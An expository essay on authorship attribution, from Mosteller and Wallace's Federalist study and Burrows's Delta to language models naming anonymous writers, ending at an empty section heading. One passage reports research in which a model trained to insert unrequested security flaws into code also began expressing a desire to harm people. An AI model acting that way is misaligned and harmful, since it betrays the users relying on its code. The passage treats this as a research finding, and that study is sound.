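# Recognising an author or character from text alone: what language models can do and what it shows about their knowledge

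## The task, and how authorship was inferred before language models

Authorship attribution means identifying who wrote a text. Scholars have attempted it for anonymous political essays and disputed literary works, and expert witnesses have attempted it for threatening letters. They nearly always compared the text with known writing by a few candidates. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, can now often name the writer of an unsigned passage without being given a list of candidates or samples of their writing.

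In April 2026 the journalist Kelsey Piper gave Anthropic's newly released Claude Opus 4.7 125 words from an unpublished draft. The passage begins with the pleasures of watching another country's political television, mentions *The West Wing*, and moves on to *Servant of the People*, a Ukrainian comedy series. Claude replied that the most likely author was Kelsey Piper. She had switched off its memory of earlier conversations, and a friend who repeated the test on his own computer got the same answer. She recounts in The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again* that ChatGPT, given the same words, guessed the columnist Matt Yglesias, and Google's Gemini guessed the blogger Scott Alexander. Piper also pointed out that the feat is smaller than it looks, because a lot of her writing is public and the passage is plainly the start of a political column, which greatly reduces the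 number of plausible authors.

### Three tasks and two kinds of cue

Piper's test is an example of open-world naming, in which the model must produce a name from a text with no list of possible authors, no samples of their writing and no web search. Most earlier research set the easier problem of choosing from a list of candidates. *Consistent yet Contextual* (Yadav, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) defines attribution this way, as finding which of *k* authors wrote a document. Authorship verification is the yes-or-no task of deciding whether the same person wrote two texts.

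How much a list of candidates helps depends on the case. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on 2,000 anonymous peer reviews written for ICML 2020, a machine-learning conference. The reviews' authorship had never become public. Without a list, Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55% of them. With the 3,672 names on the conference's public list of reviewers in the prompt, it named the right one for 76%. Some reviewers had opted out of that list, so the best possible score was 84%, and the model reached about nine-tenths of that.

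A text contains two kinds of evidence about who wrote it. Style cues lie in how the writer says something, including word choice, syntax, punctuation and rhythm. In *Rowling and "Galbraith"* (2013), the computer scientist Patrick Juola gives the example of a salad fork, which may be "to the left of" the plate, "on the left of" it, "at the left of" it or "to the left side of" it. These phrases all describe the same position, but individuals tend to settle on one and keep it. Content cues lie in what the writer says, including the topic, opinions, facts and works cited. In Piper's passage, the comparison with *The West Wing* is a content cue, and the parenthesis that drily contradicts the clause before it is a style cue.

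The two kinds are hard to pull apart in practice. When Fable 5.2 correctly attributed "Lost Child", a story that *The New Yorker* published in September 2026, to Joyce Carol Oates, its explanation listed sentence fragments without subjects, sentences that open with "For", and menacing speech without quotation marks. It then gave as decisive "this particular pairing of syntax and subject matter". (Whether such explanations describe what really produced the answer is a separate matter, and Piper thinks they are mostly invented afterwards.)

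Topic is a persistent confound in authorship attribution because people write repeatedly about the same things. Two texts by one economist will share vocabulary regardless of style, and a method that scores well on economists may have learned only who works on which topics. Desai and colleagues tested how often that knowledge alone could identify an author. They gave Claude Opus 5.5 five keywords for each of 34 new papers in computational linguistics and asked it to name two researchers who work on the problem, telling it explicitly that the question was not who wrote the paper. One of the two names belonged to a co-author for 12% of the papers. The share was 53% when the model was given the title and abstract instead of the keywords, and 76% when it was given the full text and asked who wrote the paper.

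For about half of these papers, a short description was enough to identify a co-author. The further gain from using the full paper is an imprecise measure of style, because a full paper also contains experiments and references to earlier work, and an abstract already has a writing style of its own.

### What a language model is

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of one. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (Mikros, 2025) describes the usual design, a neural network called a transformer with billions or even trillions of adjustable numbers, known as parameters or weights. Pretraining adjusts these numbers to improve the model's predictions over an enormous body of text. The result is a base model, which can only continue text. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Claude doesn't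 know who you are* suggested getting an author's name from a base model by pasting in a blog post followed by the words "Posted by" and letting the model continue. A later, different kind of training, called post-training, turns the base model into an assistant that answers when someone asks who wrote the post. What a model can recall without looking anything up is called parametric knowledge, because it is stored in the parameters. Piper's test and the measurements by Desai and colleagues relied only on this knowledge.

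### Counting "upon"

Stylometry, the statistical measurement of writing style, is much older than language models. Juola traces it at least to the logician Augustus De Morgan, who proposed in the mid-nineteenth century that average word length could settle questions of authorship. This method works, but poorly, because most people have similar averages and one person's average shifts between a personal letter and a scientific article.

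The field took its method from a study of *The Federalist*, the essays that Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay published anonymously in 1787 and 1788 to persuade New York to ratify the United States Constitution. Of the 77 essays that appeared in newspapers, 12 remained in dispute between Hamilton and Madison. Crude measures such as sentence length could not distinguish the two men's writing. In 1941 the statistician Frederick Mosteller and a colleague had found that sentences in the undisputed essays averaged 34.55 words for Hamilton and 34.59 for Madison.

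Two decades later Mosteller and Wallace (1963), in *Inference in an Authorship Problem*, counted individual words. They began by discarding most of them. In both Hamilton's and Madison's essays, the rate of "war" ranged from zero to more than 14 per thousand words, depending on whether the subject was voting or armies. They called such words "contextual" and dangerous, and preferred function words, the articles, prepositions and conjunctions that any topic requires. The word they found best distinguished the two men was "upon", which Hamilton used about 3 times per thousand words and Madison about once per 6,000.

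Suppose, then, that a disputed essay runs to 2,000 words and never uses "upon". At Hamilton's rate one would expect six occurrences, and at Madison's a third of one. The simpler of the two models that Mosteller and Wallace used treats each occurrence as a rare event that follows the Poisson distribution, under which the probability of seeing none when one expects λ is e^(−λ). This gives

- if Hamilton wrote it: e^(−6) ≈ 0.0025
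- if Madison wrote it: e^(−1/3) ≈ 0.72
- likelihood ratio: 0.72 / 0.0025 ≈ 289 in Madison's favour.

For an essay of *w* thousand words with *x* occurrences, and rates μH and μM for the two men, the general formula is

log likelihood ratio (Hamilton over Madison) = x · ln(μH/μM) − w · (μH − μM).

Each "upon" therefore multiplies the ratio in Hamilton's favour by 18. One "upon" in the same essay would reduce the evidence for Madison from 289:1 to 16:1, and a second would leave it about even.

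A likelihood ratio measures how far the evidence should move an opinion. By Bayes' theorem, the final odds equal the initial odds multiplied by the ratio. A historian who began at 1,000 to 1 for Hamilton would still favour Hamilton by about 3.5 to 1 after learning that "upon" was missing. Mosteller and Wallace therefore combined evidence from many words, 30 in the final set. If the words vary independently, which is nearly but not quite true, the logarithms of their ratios add, so many modest contributions can outweigh almost any initial opinion. To their surprise, the dullest words provided the strongest evidence. A group of eight, "to", "this", "there", "on", "of", "by", "an" and "also", outweighed even "upon".

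The two statisticians attributed all 12 disputed essays to Madison. The weakest case was No. 55, with odds of 80 to 1 after they lowered the odds to account for known exaggerations in the method, followed by No. 56 at 800 to 1. As a check, they treated 98 essays of known authorship as though each were in doubt. Their preferred version of the method classified all 98 correctly, although those essays had helped to set the rates the method used.

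A second, simpler analysis in the same paper shows that content words are weaker evidence of authorship when the topics change. Mosteller and Wallace sorted words by how likely each seemed to depend on subject matter, chose and weighted them using half of the known essays, and then tested them on the other half. A group of meaningful words that had seemed tolerably safe separated the two authors by 2.7 standard deviations on the first half but only 0.9 on the second. For a group they had thought riskier, the separation fell from 1.3 to 0.3. For "upon", it rose slightly, from 3.3 to 3.8.

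Mosteller and Wallace discounted their own largest numbers. The Poisson model assumes that a writer's rate never changes, so the figure of 289 above is too high. A more realistic model lets the rate vary from one essay to the next, and for one of Hamilton's essays the choice between the two models changed the odds by a factor of about 22,000. No model of word rates covers what they called "outrageous events", such as Madison heavily revising a draft by Hamilton. Allowing for such events, they thought that even odds of thousands to one might be a bit extreme. In *The Non-Traditional Case for the Authorship of the Twelve Disputed "Federalist" Papers*, Joseph Rudman later questioned whether they had properly chosen the comparison texts from outside *The Federalist*, and asked why most later studies of the case did not use those texts. The choice matters mainly for Madison, because at most 14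 of the 50 texts that represent him in the 1963 study come from *The Federalist* itself.

### Burrows's Delta

John Burrows, a literary scholar, wanted a measure that could rank many possible authors, not just two. His measure, Delta, calculates how much two texts differ in their use of the most common words in the whole collection, so the words don't have to be picked by hand. His first demonstration, which David Hoover summarises in *Testing Burrows's 'Delta'*, used the 150 most frequent words in verse by 25 poets of the English Restoration.

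The calculation first converts each frequency into a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which a text's use of a word lies above or below the average for the collection:

zᵢ(text) = (frequency of word i in the text − mean frequency of word i) / standard deviation of word i.

Delta is the mean absolute difference between the z-scores of two texts over *n* words:

Δ(A, B) = (1/n) · Σ |zᵢ(A) − zᵢ(B)|.

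The candidate with the smallest Delta is the proposed author. *A Mathematical Explanation of Burrows's Delta* (Stein and Argamon, 2006) points out that the collection's mean appears in both z-scores and cancels, so each term is the difference between two frequencies divided by the word's standard deviation. An example with three words and invented frequencies per thousand words shows the effect of the division.

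| Word | Standard deviation | Disputed text | Author A | Author B | Scaled difference, A | Scaled difference, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 12 | 60 | 72 | 62 | 1.00 | 0.17 |
| of | 5 | 30 | 31 | 35 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| to | 2 | 28 | 27 | 24 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| Delta (mean) | | | | | 0.57 | 1.06 |

Delta attributes the disputed text to Author A, although Author B is closer on raw counts, with differences that add up to 11 against 14 for A. Use of "the" varies widely between writers in this collection, so A's extra 12 are unremarkable, but B's difference of 4 on "to" is very unusual.

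Stein and Argamon showed that this procedure amounts to a probability model with two strong assumptions: that each word is used independently of the others, and that the distribution of word frequencies has the same shape for every author. They concluded that Delta suits only documents of a single, well-defined type. Like any method that chooses from a list of candidates, Delta also picks an author even when the true one is not on the list, unless the researcher sets a threshold beyond which the answer is "unknown".

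Linguists call a person's own variety of a language an idiolect. The usual argument for why common words can identify a writer is that an idiolect consists of combinations. Mikros gives the example of Ted Kaczynski, the American bomber known as the Unabomber. Twelve expressions linked his manifesto to his other writings, among them "at any rate", "clearly" and "presumably". None was rare individually, but their joint occurrence was. Later work on Delta that Mikros reviews is consistent with this, finding that the overall pattern of high and low frequencies across many words distinguishes an author more than the size of any one deviation does.

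### Letters, impostors and learned styles

Three developments after Delta each repaired a particular shortcoming.

Character n-grams are short runs of adjacent characters, counted in place of words. A 4-gram may be part of a word, like "nsid" in "inside", or may span two, like "n th" in "in the". Counting them captures word endings, spelling habits and punctuation without anyone choosing the features in advance, and it yields far more data from a short text. Mikros reports good results from combining n-grams of several lengths on Greek Twitter posts, which are brief and informal. The drawback is that topic affects the counts again, since "poli" will be more frequent in any text about the police or politics.

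Moshe Koppel and Yaron Winter devised the impostors method to test whether the same person wrote two texts, which makes it possible to reject every candidate. The researcher collects comparable texts by other people, the impostors. A program then picks a random subset of features and checks whether the disputed text is closer to the suspect's text than to any of the impostors' texts. It repeats this many times with different subsets. If the suspect's text is the closest often enough, the researcher concludes that the suspect wrote the disputed text, and otherwise that someone else did. The impostors' texts show how much resemblance to expect between texts by different people. The result still depends on how well they match the two texts in genre and period.

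Learned style embeddings rely least on hand-chosen features. An embedding is a list of numbers that places a text at a point in an abstract space. Researchers train a neural network on pairs of documents so that texts by the same author land closer together than texts by different authors. Yadav and colleagues note that this makes it practical to rank tens of thousands of authors. The training also rewards the network for learning topics, because authors return to the same subjects, and some recent embeddings use training data built to separate style from topic.

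Yadav and colleagues tested six ways of representing style on 40,000 authors drawn from Reddit comments, novels, mailing lists and Wikipedia. Earlier systems had mostly compared documents one by one or given each author a single average position. Allowing several clusters per author worked better with all six representations. One cluster was enough for only 21% of the author models, while 61% needed two to four and 18% needed five or more. Some clusters could reflect topic rather than style, but the improvement also appeared with two embeddings designed to resist that. If this is right, a person's style is better described as a small set of habits that depend on the setting than as one stable fingerprint.

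### J.K. Rowling as Robert Galbraith

The best-known success outside academia came in July 2013. The *Sunday Times* had received an anonymous tip on Twitter that Robert Galbraith, the first-time author of the detective novel *The Cuckoo's Calling*, was J.K. Rowling. The newspaper asked two academics, Peter Millican of Oxford and Patrick Juola of Duquesne University, to examine the text. Juola agreed on condition that he received clean electronic copies, a novel undisputedly by Rowling, and comparable novels by other writers. He got Rowling's *The Casual Vacancy* and one book each by Ruth Rendell, P.D. James and Val McDermid.

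He cut *The Cuckoo's Calling* into 11 sections and asked, for four different features, which of the four novels each section most resembled.

| Feature | Rowling | McDermid | James or Rendell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution of word lengths | 6 | 0 | 5 |
| 100 most common words | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Character 4-grams | 3 | 8 | 0 |
| Pairs of adjacent words | 9 | 2 | 0 |

The result was less clear than the newspaper story suggested. Rowling was the closest match in half of the 44 comparisons, and character 4-grams, a feature with an excellent record, gave the wrong author in 8 of the 11 sections. Juola relied on consistency, since Rowling was the only candidate who came first or second on every feature. By his calculation, which he admits is rough, a random author would rank in the top two of four candidates on all four features about one time in 16. The calculation treats the features as independent,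 but they all come from the same words, so the true chance is probably higher.

Millican's parallel analysis supplied better evidence, because he asked for a second book by each writer. Ben Zimmer reports in *Little Words Help Crack the Cuckoo's Calling Case* that *Harry Potter and the Deathly Hallows* was the second-closest match, behind *The Casual Vacancy* and ahead of all six novels by the other three writers. It ranked that high even though a story about wizards shares little subject matter with a London detective novel, and most of those six novels were crime fiction.

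When asked whether his analysis proved that Rowling wrote the book, Juola answered, "Of course not." It showed that she was the most likely of four people to have written it. The *Sunday Times* asked her agent, and within a day Rowling confirmed that she was the author.

### How much text, and what goes wrong

The disputed *Federalist* essays run from about 1,100 to 3,000 words, and Juola had a whole novel to work with. When a reader suggested analysing the tweet that started the affair, Juola replied that tweets are hard because they do not contain enough data. Yadav and colleagues required at least 100 words per document, which they describe as low compared with earlier work. To compensate, they used 50 documents per author to fit each model and 25 more to tune it.

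The example of "upon" shows why this is difficult. In a passage of 125 words, the length that Piper gave to Claude, Hamilton would be expected to use the word 0.375 times. Its absence favours Madison by e^0.35, or about 1.4 to 1, compared with 289 to 1 in the 2,000-word essay. Words more common than "upon" are more informative at that length, but not by enough to pick one writer from thousands.

Changes of genre and topic hinder attribution more than short texts do, because adding more text does not solve the problem. Yadav and colleagues describe attribution across genres as substantially harder, and they found that in genres with strong conventions, authors are most recognisable where the conventions leave them some freedom. They also found that style changes with age in most of the settings they studied. Mosteller and Wallace warned that even some function words, such as pronouns and auxiliary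 verbs, depend dangerously on context. A memoir and a manual, for example, use them differently. Mikros cites an experiment in which the same people wrote on the same topics in English and Greek, and attribution was significantly more accurate in English.

There are counterexamples, such as *The Deathly Hallows*. The *Federalist* method also worked on essays about other subjects written over a quarter of a century. However, it only had to distinguish between two men, and it used words chosen for their stability.

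All of these methods need writing samples from every candidate. Mosteller and Wallace had about 94,000 words by Hamilton and 114,000 by Madison, which they called surprisingly little for most purposes. Yadav and colleagues kept only authors with at least 100 documents. Somebody must therefore suspect the right person and obtain that person's writing before the analysis can begin. The *Sunday Times* had a tip that gave it a suspect. Piper gave Claude no writing samples for comparison, so whatever it matched those 125 words against had to be in its weights already.

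## Why predicting text should teach a model who writes how

Pretraining improves a language model's predictions by lowering its loss, the average of −ln p over the tokens of the training text, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Loss is measured in nats, and a difference of one nat is a factor of about 2.7 in probability. The loss has no term for identifying authors, but the next word depends partly on who is writing, so a model that takes the writer into account can reach a lower loss.

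Hamilton and Madison's use of "upon" can illustrate how much a model gains by identifying the writer. Suppose the training text is half by each man, and that where either "on" or "upon" would fit, Hamilton writes "upon" 50% of the time and Madison 2% (the figures are invented). A model with no information about the writer can do no better than give "upon" a probability of 26% in each of these places, for an average loss of 0.573 nats. A model that has inferred the writer from the preceding paragraphs can use 50% or 2% as appropriate, which lowers the average loss to 0.396 nats. The difference of 0.177 nats is the mutual information between author and word, and training favours any parameter change that captures some of it.

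The author is here a hidden variable, something the text never states but that affects every word of it. The ideal prediction averages over the possibilities:

P(next word | text so far) = Σ P(next word | text so far, author) · P(author | text so far), summed over authors.

A network does not have to compute this sum explicitly, but if its predictions are close to the ideal, they must change with evidence about the author roughly as the formula's do.

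In *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022), Jacob Andreas of MIT trained a small network to predict the articles in an artificial encyclopedia without telling it who had written which. The encyclopedia had 10,000 articles, each a list of ten statements by a single author. A third of the authors believed one set of propositions, a third believed another, and the rest believed both sets, including the contradictions between them. A simple classifier could then identify the type of author with 98% accuracy from the network's internal state at the fifth token of a new article. When Andreas started the network in the average state for the first type of author, it produced statements of that type 89% of the time. So prediction alone can create an internal variable for the author, at least when there are three kinds of author and they disagree sharply.

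These authors differed in their beliefs but not in their writing style. Similarly, for real documents, *The Author-Topic Model for Authors and Documents* (2012) reports that knowing who wrote a machine-learning conference paper significantly improved predictions of its words, because the model could accurately predict which topics each researcher writes about. The argument from prediction therefore gives no reason to expect a model to learn style in particular. Training reinforces both content cues and style cues in proportion to how much each helps predict the next word.

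### From prediction to a name

Bayes' theorem turns predictions about words into a judgement about the author:

P(author | text) = P(text | author) · P(author) / P(text).

The chain rule of probability breaks the likelihood, P(text | author), into the quantities that a language model produces:

ln P(text | author) = Σ ln P(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens, author).

Comparing one author with a typical other writer gives

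ln(final odds) = ln(initial odds) + Σ [ln P(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens, author) − ln P(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens, other writer)].

This is the same addition of log likelihood ratios that Mosteller and Wallace performed on 30 words, extended to every token, including punctuation and line breaks. The chain rule does not need their assumption of independence, because each term is conditioned on everything before it.

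Suppose that knowing the author raises the probability of each token by about 5% on average, an advantage of 0.05 nats per token. Suppose also that, at the start, the author is equally likely to be any of 100,000 people.

| Tokens | Total evidence (nats) | Likelihood ratio | Odds for the author |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 7.5 | 1,800 | 0.02 to 1 |
| 230 | 11.5 | 99,000 | 1 to 1 |
| 300 | 15 | 3.3 million | 33 to 1 |

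An advantage too small to notice in any one sentence thus goes from nearly useless to nearly decisive when the passage doubles in length. The initial odds matter just as much. Piper's 125 words come to a little over 150 tokens, so on these figures the answer should have been out of reach. But if the subject alone narrows the field to 100 political columnists, the same 7.5 nats give odds of about 18 to 1. (The advantage of 0.05 must then come from evidence other than the subject, or the subject counts twice.)

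The example makes generous assumptions. It treats the other 99,999 people as one typical writer, although some will write much more like the author than others. It assumes that the model has seen enough of the author's writing to predict those tokens well, and that the advantage holds when the topic or genre changes. It also assumes that the total stays close to its average. *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (2025) proves a similar result for text generated by a language model, showing that the average score per token settles near its expected value as the text grows. The proof doesn't extend to human writing.

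### Attribution by likelihood

Several research groups have used these likelihoods to attribute texts without the model having to name anyone. The basic method is to build one language model per candidate and choose the candidate whose model predicts the disputed text best. Ge, Sun and Smith (2016), in *Authorship Attribution Using a Neural Network Language Model*, did this with small networks and 16 courses. Two of the courses had the same instructor, and the neural models confused those two more often than an older method did. The researchers took this as a sign that the networks were responding more to the person than to the topic.

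In *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models*, Stropkay, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a separate model for each of eight novelists, including Jane Austen, Charles Dickens and Mark Twain. Each model was a small version of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, trained from scratch using only that novelist's writing, about 643,000 tokens of it. In all ten repetitions, with different books and samples, every model had a lower loss on a held-out book by its own novelist than on the other novelists' books.

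Another test of the method used the fifteenth *Oz* book, which the publisher credited to L. Frank Baum but scholars now attribute to his successor, Ruth Plumly Thompson. A model trained on Thompson's writing predicted the book's text better than one trained on Baum's. The two models also correctly attributed a non-Oz book by each writer, so they had learned more than the setting.

To see what the models relied on, Stropkay and colleagues retrained them on altered texts. The models reliably distinguished six of the eight authors from content words alone, five from function words alone, and three from the sequence of parts of speech alone. Content words and function words evidently both help. However, the task was easy by the standards of the field, because the models had whole books to work with and only eight authors to choose from.

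Huang, Murakami and Grieve (2025) ran a harder test in *Attributing authorship via the perplexity of authorial language models*. They further trained a separate copy of the pretrained GPT-2 on each candidate's writing, then attributed each text to the candidate whose copy gave it the lowest perplexity. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so it is lowest for the copy that predicts the text best. Across four standard collections with 13 to 62 candidates each, the method averaged 88.1% accuracy, against 87.0% for a conventional n-gram classifier. Nearly all of its advantage came from short blog posts, where it scored 83.6% and the n-gram classifier 72.3%. The n-gram classifier was slightly better on two collections of news articles.

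Since the total is a sum over tokens, one can see which tokens decided a case. In one blog post, the word "refuses" was strong evidence for the true author, while the "to" after it favoured no one, because almost anyone would write "to" there. In another, much of the evidence came from one use of "towns", by which the blogger jokingly meant the people of other towns. Huang and colleagues conclude that content words carry more information about authorship than function words, contrary to Mosteller and Wallace.

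Their evidence for this is weaker than it looks. They scored each text using one class of word at a time, and nouns did better than any class except punctuation. But nouns are also very common, and the correlations between a class's accuracy and its frequency were above 0.95. Huang and colleagues reply that they divided each score by the number of words in the class. That number is the same for every candidate, so the division cannot change which candidate wins, and scores for a common class still draw on more tokens. Bloggers also return to their favourite subjects, so their nouns may reflect topic rather than style. The reading of "towns" as style is persuasive but covers only one word.

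Their results also test the assumption of a steady advantage per token. *ALMs* (Huang, Murakami and Grieve, 2024), an earlier version of the work, shortened the texts to find how many tokens the method needed. With 50 bloggers, it reached 60% accuracy from 20 tokens and 70% from 40. With 50 news writers, it reached 60% from 70 tokens but needed 400 to reach 70%. At a constant 0.05 nats per token, those 330 extra tokens would have multiplied the odds by about 15 million. The advantage seems to differ enormously from one writer to the next. In the 2025 results, the method correctly attributed every test article by some of the news writers but only 14% of those by another, and more text helps little with a writer like that.

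Hu, Zheng and Huang (2024), in *A Bayesian Approach to Harnessing the Power of LLMs in Authorship Attribution*, removed the training step. They gave a ready-made model a sample of one candidate's writing, the sentence "Here is the text from the same author:" and then the disputed text, and recorded the probability that the model assigned to the disputed text. They repeated this for each of ten candidates and chose the one with the highest probability. With Meta's Llama-3-70B, this method identified the right author for 85% of film reviews and 82% of blog posts, where chance is 10%. With 50 candidates, it was still right for 76% of the reviews. Without the linking sentence, accuracy on the reviews with ten candidates fell from 85% to 70%, so the model's predictions depended on the statement that the author was the same.

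One of their illustrations can be compared with the worked example. A review of about 320 words had a log probability of −958.41 when it followed a sample by one reviewer and −964.51 when it followed a sample by another. The difference of 6.1 nats means the review was about 450 times as probable after the first reviewer's sample. This difference is only 0.02 nats per word, less than half of the 0.05 per token assumed above, but the model was given just one short review by each person.

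### Tracking a style and retrieving a name

In all these methods, the researcher supplies the name, because the researcher knows whose sample or whose model produced the best score. In open-world naming, the language model has to produce the name itself, and the argument from prediction supports this ability much less directly. To predict an essay well, a model needs to detect what kind of writer this is, but it needs the writer's name only when the name is likely to come next, as it is before a signature or after "Posted by". A model could therefore use a blogger's habits to predict the next paragraph better without being able to infer the blogger's name from them.

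Hu and colleagues found a gap of this sort between the information in a model's probabilities and the answers it gave. Using the probabilities of Llama-3-70B-Instruct, the post-trained version, they identified the right film reviewer 79% of the time. When they gave the same model the samples and asked who had written the review, it was right 31% of the time. The comparison is not quite fair, because the question put all ten samples into one prompt, while the other method took them one at a time. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo, from the same period, was right 69% of the time when asked. Models have also become far better at answering such questions since 2024, as Fable 5.2's results with the list of peer reviewers show.

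*Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct* (2024) reports a related result. Text written by a smaller Llama model was much more predictable to that model than text by people. This difference could have helped the model recognise its own writing, but how predictable a text was had little to do with how likely the model was to claim to have written it.

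The order in which names and texts appear may also matter. In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Lukas Berglund and colleagues found that models trained on statements of the form "A is B" often cannot answer questions that run from B to A. GPT-4, for instance, could usually name Tom Cruise's mother but was much less likely to name him when given her name. A byline normally appears above an article, so training on it teaches the model to go from the name to the prose, while naming an author requires the reverse.

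It is unclear how far this finding applies to recognising authors, because it concerns single facts, and a well-known columnist's name appears in every position, including after quotations and at the foot of reposted articles. The effect should therefore be strongest for people whose names seldom follow their words. If the finding applies, a model would name a writer who signs at the bottom more readily than an equally prolific one whose name appears only at the top. It might also imitate someone fairly well on request but fail to recognise that person's work.

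### Personas or correlations

Researchers disagree about what a model has learned when it succeeds. According to the persona account, it has something like a picture of the writer, from which both the style and the opinions follow. Andreas claims that a model predicting a text sometimes partly represents the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever probably wrote it, and that this representation then shapes its predictions. His example is a text that starts to offer evidence that rutabagas are sentient. Hardly any training documents say this, so to continue the text plausibly, a model has to estimate what else a person with that belief would think.

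People who hold this view often call the trained network a simulator. The network continues text of all kinds, and it simulates the writers and characters in its output much as a physics program simulates colliding balls. It can write as a fanatic and then as the fanatic's critic, so we should not attribute the opinions of either to the network itself.

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), researchers at Anthropic, apply the idea to chatbots, though they say it is not original to them. In their version, pretraining teaches a model to simulate a vast range of personas, including real people and fictional characters, and post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They argue that continuing a speech by Barack Obama requires a model of Obama, and that continuing a forum thread requires simulating the participants and their writing styles.

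As evidence, Marks and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers trained a model to insert security flaws into code without being asked. The model also began to express a desire to harm people. This did not happen when the training prompts explicitly requested insecure code, although the code was essentially the same. Marks and colleagues explain the difference by the sort of character who would write such code, which is a malicious one if nobody asked for the flaws and an obliging one if someone did. Wang et al. (2026), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found features inside a model that correspond to such characters.

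This is good evidence that models represent types of character and use them to generalise, but much weaker evidence that they represent a particular journalist such as Kelsey Piper. A malicious helper is a stock character with millions of examples, while telling one policy journalist from another requires much finer distinctions. Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour their model explains.

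One reply is that correlations between phrases and names would be enough to identify an author. Mosteller and Wallace recognised Madison's essays without a theory of what he thought. A network with billions of parameters could store a huge number of associations between names and pet phrases, subjects, favourite comparisons and punctuation habits, and add them up to produce a name. In Piper's case, American political television, a drily contradictory parenthesis and an interest in Ukraine might each point weakly towards her, without the model representing anyone's beliefs or intentions.

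Andreas's encyclopedia experiment does not refute this. A table of which statements tend to occur in the same articles would separate his three types of author quite well. He allows that a purely syntactic model might yet explain the predictions in another experiment, on how models keep track of objects in a story.

The Bayesian argument does not settle the matter either, because it shows only that training rewards information about the author, in whatever form the network stores it. The boundary between the two accounts is also unclear. If a set of correlations could predict what a writer would say about a subject she had never written about, it would be hard to say what a persona would add.

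### What each account predicts

The accounts differ most clearly in what they predict when a writer does something new. Suppose an economics blogger writes a ghost story. If the model has a picture of the person, it should recognise some of the blogger's ways of thinking and still name the blogger. If it has only associations between names and familiar material, its guesses should shift towards people who write ghost stories. A correct guess would not prove the persona account, though, because associations with "upon" or with semicolons would also survive the change. A stricter test is to have someone else paraphrase or translate the text, which removes the writer's phrases and rhythms but leaves the reasoning. If the persona account is right, that reasoning should still help the model identify the writer. Even then, the model could link a distinctive opinion directly to a name, so the best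 test texts would express views that the writer had never published.

Another test is whether a model can describe a writer who is absent from its training data. A model that builds a picture of whoever is writing should be able to do this, and its conclusions about the writer's profession, background or outlook should fit together. Associations with names could not explain this ability. A defender of the deflationary account would have to extend it to associations between phrases and kinds of people. That is reasonable, but it brings the account much closer to its rival.

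Wrong answers are informative too. A model might confuse two writers because they think alike or because they cover the same subjects, and the persona account predicts more mistakes of the first kind. ChatGPT's guess that Matt Yglesias wrote Piper's draft doesn't show which kind of mistake it made, because both of them write about politics and public policy. Testing the prediction would require pairs of writers who share a temperament but no subject, and pairs who share a subject but no temperament.

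The persona account also implies that a model uses one internal representation of an author for the author's name, style and opinions. A model that recognises a writer should therefore be able to imitate that writer, allowing for the difficulty of retrieving the name, and changing the representation should alter all three together. If the model instead had separate associations for each, a researcher could remove the name without making the model's predictions of the prose worse.

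## Experiments that give the model candidates to choose from

Most controlled experiments supply the candidates, so the model doesn't have to retrieve a name. The prompt contains the disputed text and a sample of each candidate's writing, usually under an anonymous label, and the model has to pick the sample written by the same person. Burrows designed Delta for the same task.

### Prompts that ask for a comparison

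Huang, Chen and Shu (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Identify Authorship?*, tested OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo on emails by managers at Enron, the American energy company, and on blog posts from 2004 and earlier. The posts were short, averaging 79 tokens for the top five bloggers. For each text it had to attribute, the model saw one text by each of 10 or 20 candidates. The test was zero-shot, meaning the model had no training for the task or worked examples.

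Accuracy depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. With ten bloggers, the model identified 11 of 30 texts correctly when the prompt only described the task. It identified 26 correctly with a second prompt, called Linguistically Informed Prompting, which told it to ignore topic and reason from features that forensic linguists use, such as modal verbs, punctuation, rare words, sarcasm and misspellings. On the emails, the second prompt raised the score from 22 to 27. With only 30 texts, the 95% confidence interval for the 26 correct answers runs from about 70% to 95%.

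Later that year Schmidt, Gorovaia and Yamshchikov (2024), in *Sui Generis*, tried the same approach on Latin sermons by 22 early Christian authors, including Augustine and Jerome. They cut the sermons into passages of about 250 or 500 words and gave GPT-4o one sample per candidate.

Both groups compared the language model with two simpler methods. One, TF-IDF, counts words and gives more weight to those that few documents contain. The other turns each text into an embedding, using BERT, a small language model from 2018, or its Latin relative LaBerta, and picks the nearest candidate. Neither method was trained on the candidates.

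| Texts | Candidates | GPT-4 Turbo or GPT-4o, best prompt | BERT or LaBerta | TF-IDF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blog posts | 10 | 87% | 50% | 20% |
| Blog posts | 20 | 63% | 33% | 5% |
| Emails | 10 | 90% | 47% | 27% |
| Emails | 20 | 80% | 45% | 8% |
| Latin sermons, 500 words | 10 | 36% | 42% | 26% |
| Latin sermons, 500 words | 22 | 21% | 36% | 6% |

The GPT-4 models beat word counting throughout, but GPT-4o did worse than the Latin specialist on the longer passages. GPT-4o beat both baselines in one setting, which used 250 words and five candidates. Word counting was also at a disadvantage, because it has almost no data to use when each candidate supplies a single short post. The n-gram classifier in Huang, Murakami and Grieve's study did far better on blog posts because it could train on each blogger's writing.

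In *T5 meets Tybalt*, Hicke and Mimno (2023) trained the language model T5 to attribute passages from early modern English plays and compared it with a variant of Delta. Delta was more accurate on long passages, while T5 did remarkably well on passages of 5 to 450 words. T5 also made wrong attributions with high confidence, and Hicke and Mimno advised against using such models in court.

### Does a list of features help?

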